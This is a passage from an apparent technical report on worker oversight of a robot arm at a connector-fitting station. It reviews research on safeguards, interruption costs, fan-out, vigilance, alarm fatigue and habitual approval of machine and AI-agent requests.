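| Pressing in a connector | The connector may look seated when it is not | Arm withdrawn, unit on its way to the tray for unchecked units |
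| Pouring a liquid | The liquid keeps flowing | Beaker upright, arm stopped |
| Moving close to a worker's hand | None, unless the arm is already pressing on the hand | Arm stopped at once, with a way to free the hand |

How the arm should stop also depends on why it has to stop. An over-reliance alert is rarely urgent, so the arm can usually finish the pour or put the part down first. If the worker gets too close, the arm has to stop immediately, whatever it is holding. Engineers must make this stop safe in advance, for example with a gripper that keeps its hold without power. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new Part 1 requires a robot to hold a safe position when the power fails, and explicitly covers gravity and stored energy.

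Part 2 of the ISO standard does not cover the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as molten metal, acids and bases. Even if it complies with the standard, a factory whose robot pours acid would need to assess separately what should happen to a half-finished pour.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing a robot's authorization at random points and checking its response against the approved exit plan. The timing should be random because a test that always begins between two units would never interrupt the arm while it was pressing in a connector. The engineers should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the robot's actuators.

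After a protective stop or a period of manual work, the arm should stay still until the worker deliberately restarts it from a position where they can see that the fixture is clear. The detector should never restart the arm, because a worker who seems attentive again may still have a hand in the fixture.

### Whether higher trust means riskier behaviour

Even with speed limits and protective stops, people may ignore a robot that is clearly malfunctioning. Legler and Bullinger studied this in *How to achieve human-centered automation* (2025), using a heavy industrial arm in a model factory. Their 48 participants, mostly students, attached eight strips of tape to a car's front axle carrier while the arm held it. The arm moved at up to 2,300 mm/s in its own zone, slowed to 500 mm/s when it entered the shared zone, and stopped before anyone could approach. Participants then adjusted the height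 of the part with hand gestures, and the arm followed at 250 mm/s.

In some rounds, the experimenters secretly made the arm jerk in the opposite direction to the participant's hand for about ten seconds. They had told participants to stop and return to a safety zone if they noticed anything abnormal. Legler and Bullinger counted a failure as ignored if a participant started attaching the tape within 8.5 seconds, while the arm was still moving. Half the participants had coloured lights on the arm and a display that warned of failures and explained them. The other half had neither.

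Each round consisted of five assembly cycles, and the failures came in the first and third. Participants without the lights and display ignored 47% of the failures in the first cycle and 42% in the third, compared with 5% and 3% for participants who had them. Time pressure made no difference.

The evidence that trust caused the risky behaviour is much weaker. Among participants without the display, those who trusted the robot more tended to ignore more failures, but the correlation was modest (0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1), and Legler and Bullinger do not mark it as significant. There was no correlation among those with the display, who ignored almost no failures. They also tested whether the display worked by lowering trust, and found a significant effect of this kind only under time pressure.

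Participants rated their trust after each round, so what they did during the round could have affected their trust. Someone who paid no attention to a failure had little reason to trust the robot less afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that a clear failure warning changes what people do, but not that higher trust makes them behave more dangerously.

Many participants who ignored the failures had probably noticed them, since both groups reported feeling worse during the failures. But the failures were harmless, and participants believed they would earn more for working quickly, so carrying on may have seemed sensible. The arm's speed limits applied to every participant and did not make them respond to a malfunction, so the arm at the connector station should announce a fault as well as slow down.

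### Whether changes in motion add to the workload

In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) found no sign that people find it tiring to keep adapting to a robot that changes its speed and distance. Their 111 participants, who were not robot experts, interacted with a robot that sped up or slowed down as it moved out of their way and kept either a short or a long distance. Everyone experienced all four combinations and rated the workload of each.

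Average workload ranged only from 2.38 to 2.56 across conditions, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 in each. The change in speed (p = .353), the distance (p = .491) and the combination of the two (p = .340) had no significant effect. A second score, weighted by how much each aspect of workload mattered to the participant, gave the same result.

This makes it less likely that a brief change in the arm's motion would burden the worker. But the participants judged only short encounters, so the experiment would not have detected any frustration that could develop over a shift spent waiting for a slow arm.

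Participants did rate the robot as more hesitant, fragile, weak and rough when it slowed down to avoid them than when it sped up. A worker who sees the connector arm slow down might therefore think it is unsure about the joint, when the station has slowed it because the worker stopped looking. A short message giving the real reason, such as "Slower while hands are near the fixture", would help prevent this.

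### Whether safeguards invite more reliance

People who feel protected may take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. Safety researchers writing in Medical Xpress (2023) explain that safety measures also lower people's perception of risk. The World Economic Forum's *Risk Compensation* describes an experiment in which roofers working at a virtual height of six metres took 55% more risk when they had full safety gear. Similarly, *Is it worth the risk* (Bier, Hafner and colleagues, 2022) cites an observation that taxi drivers drove more riskily if their cars had anti-lock brakes.

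Taking more risks does not necessarily lead to more injuries. If roofers take 55% more risk, their gear still makes them safer overall as long as it reduces the harm from each risk by more than about 35%. A safeguard is useless only if the change in behaviour cancels its whole benefit. According to the theory of risk homeostasis, this happens because people adjust their behaviour until they are back at the level of risk they accept. Bier and colleagues are critical of this theory.

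Two of the robot experiments also give some reason to doubt that visible safeguards always make people careless. The slowing robot in the study by Lopez and colleagues looked hesitant, which is unlikely to make people rely on it more. The lights and display that Legler and Bullinger tested made people respond to failures far more often. But neither study compared people working with and without a speed limit, so neither shows whether workers pay less attention to an arm that slows down for them.

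At the connector station, risk compensation threatens the product more than the worker. A protective stop still prevents most collisions when the worker becomes careless, but slowing the arm doesn't make up for less checking. Suppose the arm misjudges 40 joints in a shift of 400 glossy connectors. A worker who checks one unit in ten will catch about four of them. If the slower arm leads the worker to assume that enough care is already being taken, and they check only one unit in twenty, they will catch about two.

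### Choosing between a safeguard and a request

Slowing the arm or keeping it farther away does not reveal a badly seated connector, a wrong part or a weak weld, so the choice between a physical safeguard and a verification request depends mainly on what could go wrong:

| | Physical safeguard | Verification request |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the worker's attention | No | Yes |
| The arm moves towards the worker's hand | Prevents contact or makes it less severe | Comes too late, unless the arm waits for an answer before moving |
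| The arm fits the wrong part or makes a bad weld | Makes no difference, unless the worker uses the extra time to look | Can catch the fault if the worker examines the right evidence |
| Cost of a false alarm | A slower cycle | The worker's time and patience |

A station may need both to ask for checks and to slow the robot, with a separate trigger for each. It should ask a worker who has not used the gauge for 40 units to measure the next joint. If a worker keeps reaching into the fixture without looking at the arm, the arm should slow down, even if they measure every joint. A single over-reliance score would combine these two habits and could easily trigger the wrong response.

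Verification requests can also create a need for safeguards. To measure both latches, the worker has to reach into the fixture, where the arm normally works. Every extra check exposes them to the arm again, including the many checks that a false alarm sets off. A certified standstill function should hold the arm in place while the worker is measuring, because an ordinary program pause could end without warning.

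## What checks cost in time and output

The arm stands still while the worker measures the latches, but the measuring is only part of the lost time. Suppose one check at the connector station causes 18 seconds of delay. The six seconds assumed earlier covers only the review:

| Part of the delay | Length | What the worker does | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 7 s | Finishes fitting the cable to the previous unit | Stands idle |
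| Reviewing | 6 s | Measures both latches | Stands idle |
| Resumption lag | 5 s | Puts the gauge away and gets back into the cable work | Can start on the next unit |

If the worker and the arm take turns, so that neither can get ahead of the other, the station loses all 18 seconds. The average loss is:

added time per cycle = share of cycles checked × delay per check

With a 60-second cycle, the station makes 400 units in a shift of 400 minutes. Checks reduce that as follows:

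| Cycles checked | Added time per cycle | Units per shift | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 400 | 0% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 s | 388 | 3% |
| 91 in 400 | 4.1 s | 374 | 6% |
| All | 18 s | 308 | 23% |

The third row uses the 91 alerts per shift from the earlier example of a detector that runs all day. Nearly two-thirds of those alerts were false, so about 16 of the 26 units were lost by interrupting a worker who was relying on the arm appropriately.

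The loss is smaller if the worker or the arm has time to spare. If the cable work sets the station's pace, the seven seconds of waiting add no delay, because the worker spends them fitting a cable. Each check then adds 11 seconds, and checking every cycle cuts output by about 15%. If the arm sets the pace, the resumption lag adds no delay, each check adds 13 seconds, and checking every cycle cuts output by about 18%. A factory should therefore find out whether the worker or the arm is slower before it estimates the time and output lost to checks.

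### When the rest of the line can absorb the delay

A production line can run only as fast as its slowest station, the bottleneck. Suppose the station after the connector station needs 75 seconds per unit. The connector station then has 15 spare seconds per cycle, and checking one unit in ten uses an average of 1.8 of them. The line's output stays the same if one or two finished units are kept between the stations, so that the next station has work during a check. Without those units, each 18-second check makes the next station wait three seconds.

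Checking every unit would raise the connector station's cycle to 78 seconds and make the station the line's new bottleneck. The line's output would fall by about 4%, far less than the 23% drop for the station considered alone.

If the connector station is already the bottleneck, no other station can make up the lost time. Labour costs are highest where one conveyor moves all the units together. On such a line with 12 workers, a single check can leave the other 11 idle for 18 seconds each, a total of more than three minutes of paid time.

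The arm could instead put doubtful units on a tray and carry on, leaving the worker to measure them during a quiet moment. This removes most of the delay, but the arm may press in many more bad connectors before anyone measures the first.

### Getting back to the interrupted task

The resumption lag is the easiest of the three parts of the delay to overlook, because the worker already looks busy again. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) measured it in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, in three experiments where people programmed a simulated video recorder and had to keep switching to another task. People took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. The researchers tested the explanation that the goal of a suspended task fades from memory, quickly at first and then more slowly, unless the person can rehearse it.

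Monk and colleagues also cite an experiment by Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones, in which people took longer to resume a puzzle after an 18-second interruption than after a six-second one. A shorter check may therefore save time both during the review and when people return to their work.

In *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, Hodgetts and Jones found that people resumed a task faster if they had a moment to prepare before the interruption, and more slowly if the visual cues had changed when they returned. The station should therefore announce a check a few seconds ahead and leave the half-fitted cable where it was.

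The time lost also depends on the kind of check. *The Effects of Interruption Similarity and Complexity on Assembly Operation Performance* (2016) tested 18 people on a mock assembly job. They took longer to resume work when the interrupting task resembled the assembly. Measuring latches is similar to fitting cables because both involve small parts on the same housing, so five seconds may be optimistic.

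The same participants worked more productively after interruptions than in a trial without any. The journal version, *The effects of interruption similarity and complexity on performance* (2016), suggests that complex interruptions may make people more mentally alert. But the station gains only if the faster work afterwards more than makes up for the whole delay, and the effect could fade as workers get tired.

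### Choosing the moment

The station can usually delay a request until the worker has finished a cable. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested the value of such a delay. Fifty people did office-style computer tasks of about 30 seconds each, such as adding numbers or answering questions about a text. Other tasks of about 20 seconds, close to the length of a check, appeared either halfway through a main task or between two of them.

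| Measure | Interrupted during tasks | Interrupted between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 10 main tasks | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Annoyance, from 1 to 25 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Rise in anxiety, on a scale from 20 to 80 | 11.7 | 6.3 |

People interrupted in the middle of a task needed 32 to 34 seconds of working time to complete it, compared with 29 seconds for uninterrupted tasks. The slowdown ranged from 3% for filling in a form to 27% for counting words. These times exclude the interruption itself, so the extra time was mostly spent getting back into the task.

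The 3% to 27% figure comes from comparing interrupted and uninterrupted tasks within one group, although the paper's abstract presents it as the difference between interrupting during tasks and between them. The two groups' overall times on the main tasks did not differ significantly (p = .69). The experiment is therefore good evidence that waiting for a break prevents errors and annoyance, but weak evidence that it saves time.

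The extra errors also appeared in tasks that ran without interruption. People who could be interrupted at any moment made about as many errors in those tasks as in the interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these people were holding back some of their attention for the next interruption. Unpredictable requests at the connector station could likewise lead to badly fitted cables on units for which the arm requested no check.

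Assembly work may be more forgiving than office work. Kolbeinsson, Thorvald and Lindblom (2017), in *Coordinating the interruption of assembly workers in manufacturing*, had people fit front wheels to pedal cars in a simulated factory, complete with recorded factory noise. From time to time, a message on a mobile device told them to walk about four metres to a terminal and enter a code. The analysis covers 24 people, who each experienced four arrangements:

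- Immediate: a loud alert that continued until they dismissed it
- Negotiated: a single alert, which they could answer when they chose
- Mediated: an alert at a chosen break, either between two wheels or between two cars
- Scheduled: alerts every three minutes

All four arrangements slowed assembly compared with uninterrupted work, and the effect was large (a partial eta squared of 0.27, where researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large). But neither assembly time nor the number of assembly errors differed significantly between the arrangements. Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that people could see from the half-finished car where to continue. Participants also tended to finish what their hands were doing before responding, even to the immediate alert, so few interruptions came mid-action.

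Many people missed alerts that came between two wheels, but not those that came between two cars. Similarly, *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* found that students planning a trip resumed more slowly and reported a higher workload when interrupted at small breaks within a subtask than at larger ones. The connector station should therefore request a check after the worker completes a cable, not between two steps of fitting it. If the worker misses a request, the arm could wait a minute instead of seven seconds.

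Participants responded fastest to immediate alerts but found them stressful, and one thought they could become hard to handle over a longer period. These alerts suit rare, urgent checks better than checks on one unit in ten.

### When the robot asks the question

A physical robot that interrupts its partner may harm goodwill more than performance. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) had 30 students walk to a workstation while remembering ten words. A hidden operator controlled a wheeled robot that had to bring the right pen. In 15 of the 16 trials, the robot asked where the student was going, and each exchange took about five seconds.

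Students recalled 75.3% of the words without a question and between 74.9% and 75.8% with one, depending on the distance, timing and wording. Asking the question at the start of the walk rather than in the middle made no significant difference. But students rated the robot significantly less helpful when it asked questions, usually by less than one point on a five-point scale.

This experiment could not show how much time a question adds, because a metronome set everyone's walking pace and left time to answer. The trial without a question also always came first, when students may have been fresher and liked the robot more. Still, given the ratings, workers at the connector station could come to dislike the requests even if their output hardly falls, and someone who resents a check may not do it carefully.

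A robot can also try to judge when its partner is free. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) describes a mobile robot that did this with high accuracy. People kept up their own performance when it interrupted them, and timing its interruptions well improved the robot's performance. This fits the idea that good timing mainly shortens the wait.

### One worker serving several robots

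If checks are infrequent, one worker can serve several arms. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, provide a way to estimate how many. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction effort (IE) is what the person puts into dealing with the robot each time, which for simplicity can be measured in seconds. Two quantities follow:

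share of the person's time that one robot takes = IE ÷ (IE + NT)

number of robots one person can serve = (IE + NT) ÷ IE

The second quantity, fan-out, is the number of arms one worker can serve. In this example, the worker no longer fits cables and only does checks, each of which takes 18 seconds including the walk to the arm. An arm that needs a check every ten cycles has a neglect time of 600 seconds, which gives a fan-out of about 34. Checking every cycle reduces the neglect time to 60 seconds and the fan-out to about four.

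Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the person has to choose which one to help and then work out what it was doing. They also found that people who trust a robot less step in sooner, which shortens the neglect time, meaning how long the robot is left alone. A factory that bases its staffing on neglect time can therefore overestimate how many arms an over-reliant worker can serve, because that worker leaves each arm alone for longer.

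Fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, varies widely between tasks. In a remote search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) put it at 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, which studied a search task with simulated robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. For drone inspection, *FleetScape* (2026) estimates that each drone needs attention about every 263 seconds and that a manual takeover lasts about 38 seconds. If every interaction were a takeover, one pilot could serve about seven drones.

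These estimates assume that robots ask for help one at a time, but in practice requests coincide and form a queue. The next table uses a standard queueing model in which each arm asks for a check after ten cycles on average, at random moments, and the length of a check varies around 18 seconds:

| Arms per worker | Share of the worker's time spent on checks | Average wait before a check starts | Output lost by each arm |
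|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0 s | 3% |
| 10 | 29% | 6 s | 4% |
| 20 | 57% | 19 s | 6% |
| 34 | 89% | 73 s | 13% |

At the theoretical limit of 34 arms, each arm waits for the worker four times as long as the check takes. A maximum of 20 arms would be more sensible and would leave the worker some time to rest.

The model also assumes that the arms' requests are unrelated, but a glossy batch could reach all the arms on the same morning. If ten arms then needed a check on every unit, the worker's limit of 200 checks an hour would reduce each arm's output from 60 units an hour to 20. The queue would be longest when the checks were most useful, so the factory would need extra people ready to help.

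*Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes a similar calculation for robots that learn manipulation tasks with occasional human help. Depending on the task, people intervened for 21 to 45 seconds per 1,030 to 2,472 seconds of robot running time. At those rates, ten robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. The paper notes that these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long the waits can be, and it did not test ten robots together.

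*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested one person guiding four robots at once. Twenty tasks could take up to 100 minutes of the operator's time when done one by one, but only 25 minutes when done in groups of four. However, planning in groups took slightly longer and succeeded less often, and the system waited an average of 15 seconds for human input, twice the wait assumed for the connector station.

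Interruptions need not make people worse at supervising robots. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023) had 39 people monitor several remote robots while robot faults or unrelated messages interrupted them. Their task performance did not change significantly.

### A button that people press only when something goes wrong

A robot that never asks for a check avoids this waiting but depends on people to report its errors. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) tried this with a robot waiter in a mock restaurant. Customers could press one button on a tablet to report an error without explaining it. A language model then worked out the likely mistake from the order and the robot's actions so far, and made a new plan.

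The robot delivered the right items in 21 of 38 tasks (55%) without the button and in 43 of 50 (86%) with it. Only eight of the 43 successes followed a button press, and without those eight the success rate would have been 35 of 50 (70%). The button therefore accounts for about 16 points of the 31-point increase. The rest probably reflects chance or differences between the two sessions, which had different participants.

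Users pressed the button just eight times in 50 tasks. Terashima and colleagues measured burden only through questionnaires, which 36 people answered in each condition. On a five-point scale, average agreement that the robot sometimes made them anxious was 3.1 without the button and 2.2 with it. The researchers conclude that simple interactions need not create a bad experience. They did not measure how long a press and a new plan delayed the order, so there is no figure for lost output.

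The robot went wrong in 15 of the 50 tasks with the button, and users rescued eight of them. Nobody noticed the mistake in some of the others, even though participants were watching the robot closely at an event. A worker who has stopped looking at the joints would notice even fewer mistakes. Adding a stop button to the connector station wouldn't slow work while the arm performs well, but it can't replace asking people to verify the joints when they have stopped checking.

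### What an early catch saves

A check also saves production time when it catches a fault that would later have caused scrap, rework or a stoppage. The interruption and supervision experiments did not measure such losses, and none took place on a working production line, so a factory would have to work out the savings from its own records. The calculation below uses invented figures to show which quantities matter.

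Assume that the connector station is the bottleneck, that every joint the arm misjudges is a bad one that it passes, and that a check always catches it. The average saving per check is the share of bad joints multiplied by the line time that each would have cost:

| What happens to a bad joint that nobody catches | Line time lost | Saved per check, glossy connectors (10% bad) | Saved per check, old connectors (0.2% bad) |
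|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap: the final test rejects the unit, and the station makes another | 60 s | 6 s | 0.1 s |
| Rework: the unit returns to the station for repair | 240 s | 24 s | 0.5 s |
| Stoppage: the loose connector jams the test equipment | 600 s | 60 s | 1.2 s |

A check takes 18 seconds. Checking the old connectors lowers output overall, even if each bad joint would stop the line for ten minutes. Checking the glossy ones raises output if bad joints lead to rework on the line or to stoppages, but not if the factory scraps the units. Repairs at a separate bench use labour and parts but no bottleneck time, so avoiding them saves money without raising output.

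Whether a check saves time by reducing rework depends on how many defects it catches. People who double-checked a robot's circuit boards caught only about two-thirds of the defects it had missed. At that rate, the saving falls from 24 seconds to 16, which is less than the time the check takes. This calculation leaves out injuries and harm to customers, so a check that lowers output can still be worth making.

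The largest saving may come from ending a run of faults. If the worker checks one glossy unit in ten, they will find the first bad joint after about 100 units on average. By then, the station has spent three minutes on ten checks, and nine bad joints have left it. If someone then adjusts the camera for the new coating, the remaining 300 units of the shift will contain about 30 fewer undetected bad joints. Even if each would only have led to a scrapped unit, that saves 30 minutes of bottleneck time. The factory gets this benefit only if someone who can adjust the camera hears about the failed check. Otherwise, the worker will go on catching one bad joint in ten until the batch runs out.

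## Fatigue and adaptation to repeated checks

The cost estimates so far treat the ninetieth check of a shift as if it were as careful as the first. In practice, the worker may have stopped noticing faults, become tired, or learned that most requests are pointless. They may also have come to answer without thinking. All of these can look the same in the station's records, as quick checks that find nothing, but they need different remedies:

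| Process | What happens | How researchers measure it | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | The worker detects fewer rare faults the longer they watch for them | Faults caught and false alarms over time | Short breaks, a change of task, feedback |
| Mental fatigue | Sustained effort makes careful work harder | Workload questionnaires, heart activity, skin conductance | Rest or lighter work |
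| Alarm fatigue | The worker takes requests less seriously because most find nothing | Response rates and times at different rates of false requests | Fewer false requests |
| Habitual approval | Approving becomes automatic | Approval rates, effort spent on each review, planted errors caught | A request that a click cannot satisfy |

### Missing rare faults as time passes

Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of the vigilance decrement in 1948. In their review *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that he found a reliable decline in detection after the first half hour. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decrement typically begins within 20 to 35 minutes and that half of the decline occurs in the first 15.

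Time alone does not explain the decline in vigilance. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021) had people watch dots move towards an object in the middle of a screen. Most dots turned away in time, and participants had to press a button when one did not (a target). Each person did the task for about 30 minutes with frequent targets (half of the relevant dots) and about 30 minutes with rare ones (6%).

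The same participants did the same task for the same length of time with rare targets and with frequent ones. With rare targets, they missed 40% in the first block of just under two minutes and 76% in the last. With frequent targets, misses fell from 29% to about 17%. The figures for single blocks of rare targets are rough because each block contained only two targets per person, but the gap between the conditions was clear from the fourth block onwards.

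A worker who catches fewer faults may have become worse at telling good joints from bad ones, or just more reluctant to reject a joint. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms, which here are sound joints that the worker rejects. The ability to tell the joints apart is d′, the measure that Okamura and Yamada used for drone inspections:

d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound joints rejected)

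The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose a worker who inspects joints by eye catches 80% of faults early in the shift and 60% later. The false alarms help to show why:

| Worker's state | Faults caught | Sound joints rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the shift | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Later: more reluctant to reject | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
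| Later: less able to see the difference | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Later: not looking at one joint in four | 60% | 7.5% | 1.7 |

The last case looks like a mixture of the two before it, and Klein and Feltmate warn that the cases can be hard to distinguish in the data. Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which explanation is right. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes a recent argument that much of the decline comes from people becoming more cautious about reporting a target because of motivation and effort. If a factory counts only the faults its workers catch, it cannot tell whether they need a rest or a reminder that rejecting a sound joint does little harm.

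People also seem more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained one. When targets were more common, people reported a larger share of them and also raised more false alarms. Both rates tended to fall over time, while d′ stayed the same.

A gauge protects against most of this because its reading decides whether the joint passes. The decline matters more for inspection by eye and for noticing faults in units the station hasn't requested a check on. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect.

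### Effort and physical strain

Mental fatigue builds up gradually during tedious but demanding work. To estimate how demanding an assembly task is while someone is doing it, Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2022), in *Pick the Right Co-Worker*, filmed 14 students and staff as they put together aluminium profiles and small parts. An assistant fetched some of the parts. Each participant did three ten-minute sessions in random order:

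- A person fetched the parts.
- A robot arm fetched them, but the participant had to authorise every movement on a tablet, and the robot gave no feedback.
- The arm fetched them by itself as the participant moved through the instructions, and a screen showed what it was doing.

Participants' median workload score was 52.5 when they authorised every movement of the robot arm and 40.3 when it worked by itself, on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. A heart rhythm measure that the researchers use as a sign of mental effort was also significantly higher with authorisation.

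This fits the idea that constant approval is tiring, but the session with approvals also lacked feedback and left less room to work in parallel. Not knowing what the arm was doing could account for much of the difference. The ratings are also puzzling because the human assistant produced the highest median, 56.7, even though people new to robots showed less effort on the heart measure with the human than when authorising the robot. Ten minutes is enough to measure how demanding a task is, but not how tired it would make someone by the end of a shift.

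The camera system estimated mental effort from signs such as where people looked and how often they went back to the instructions. Its score correlated with the heart measure in 13 of the 14 participants, and the correlation was statistically significant in seven. A factory might be able to use the score to notice strain without attaching sensors to workers. But the score treats time spent looking at the robot as a sign of mental effort, while a detector of over-reliance would treat it as good monitoring. Anyone using both at the same workstation would need to decide how to interpret long looks at the robot.

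Greater control can also require more physical effort. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025), ten people lined up the halves of waterproof electrical connectors, and a robot arm pushed them together. Each trial involved four connectors. In one design, participants guided the arm by hand for every push. In another, the arm pushed by itself, and participants guided it only to repair a failed push.

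| Average result | Person guides every push | Arm works by itself and accepts help |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Physical fatigue (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Mental fatigue (1 to 5) | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Energy the person used on the arm | 31.8 J | 8.9 J |
| Time per trial | 64 s | 167 s |

One participant felt relatively safe under full control because the arm never moved on its own. However, full control felt significantly safer only than a third design, in which the arm could not correct itself after wrongly detecting that someone wanted to guide it (3.4). Full control was also the fastest design, partly because an arm moving by itself near a person had to go slowly.

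Lifting a 3 kg weight by one metre takes only about 30 J, so the tiredness probably came from repeatedly pushing the robot's arm into place. Huang and colleagues point to abrupt forces during the pushes. A factory that hands a step back to workers to restore their attention should check that the step does not tire their arms.

### Requests that rarely find anything

People respond less to an alarm that has repeatedly been false, which *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) calls the cry-wolf effect. At the connector station, workers will probably judge a request by whether it turns up a bad joint. In the earlier example of a detector that runs all day, about 4% of checks found one. At that rate, a worker has a 44% chance of finding no bad joints in the first 20 checks, and might reasonably conclude that the requests are useless.

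The clearest recent signs of alarm fatigue come from software agents, AI programs that do tasks on a computer and often ask for permission first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about what agents did to users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

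These reports show that some people switch off a safeguard when it prompts them too often, and what can happen next. They do not show how common this is, since users whose agents caused no trouble had little to report. They also do not separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of the number of requests. To isolate alarm fatigue, an experiment would have to give every group the same number of requests and vary only the share that were justified. A better detector would help if people ignored more requests when fewer were justified, but even a perfect one could trigger too many requests if the number mattered more.

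### Approving out of habit

A person can also approve requests automatically without losing confidence in them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what an agent may do, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and during each session the text of one request changed to an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, which the company was about to make the default,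 blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like a habit forming, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had none of their own work at risk. The result is strong evidence that requiring a click is a poor safeguard, but weaker evidence of how quickly it gets worse with repetition.

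Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval. This may be because plans are wrong more often than commands are unsafe, but people may also take more care over one substantial decision than over dozens of small ones. If they do, a single request about a new batch of connectors would work better than a separate question for each unit.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same habit in real work, examining 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people who each did at least ten. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the code in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths of the reviews, ordered by experience, written comments fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become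 more lenient in general.

Better code could explain the rise in approvals, because the agents received updates during the study and the researchers had no measure of quality. It could also explain some of the fall in comments, since good code needs fewer. Yu and colleagues think habit is more likely, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out better code. They also found that the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because code sat in a queue for longer. If a station timed its checks from the request to the answer, the time a worker spent finishing a cable could likewise be mistaken for careful inspection.

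Habitual approval may be hard to detect as it develops. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* found that reviewers' approval rates rose in a roughly straight line, so a trigger based on sudden changes would miss the rise. Asking people might not help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, participants could describe having become less careful but might not recognise it while it was happening.

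If workers spend a long time approving a robot's work rather than doing it themselves, the skill they need to check it could also weaken. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents wears down people's judgement and knowledge of the task, and they recommend regular practice without the machine. Their position paper draws on studies of many kinds of AI use, so it does not show how fast a factory worker would lose these skills. However, a worker who has never seated a connector by hand is less likely to recognise a loose one by feel.

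### What drivers learned from attention reminders

Cars offer the largest field test of escalating requests for attention. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 first-time users of such a system as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded 3,858 attention reminders over 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot switched on.

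Autopilot judged attention by whether the driver turned the steering wheel slightly. If it detected no such force, it went through up to four stages:

| Stage | Signal | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A message on the central screen and a flashing blue light | None |
| 2 | A red icon, faster flashing and one short tone | None |
| 3 | Two short tones | None |
| 4 | A large red icon and a continuous tone | The car slows down, and automatic steering is unavailable for the rest of the drive |

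About 98% of the reminders ended at the first stage. Over the month, drivers became better at avoiding the later stages but set off more first-stage reminders:

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
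| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers whose hands were off the wheel responded to reminders just as quickly in the fourth week as in the first, so they had not learned to ignore them. But by the fourth week they took their hands away again about a second sooner, and spent more of the time around a reminder looking away from the road or doing something else. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do other things before the system would escalate.

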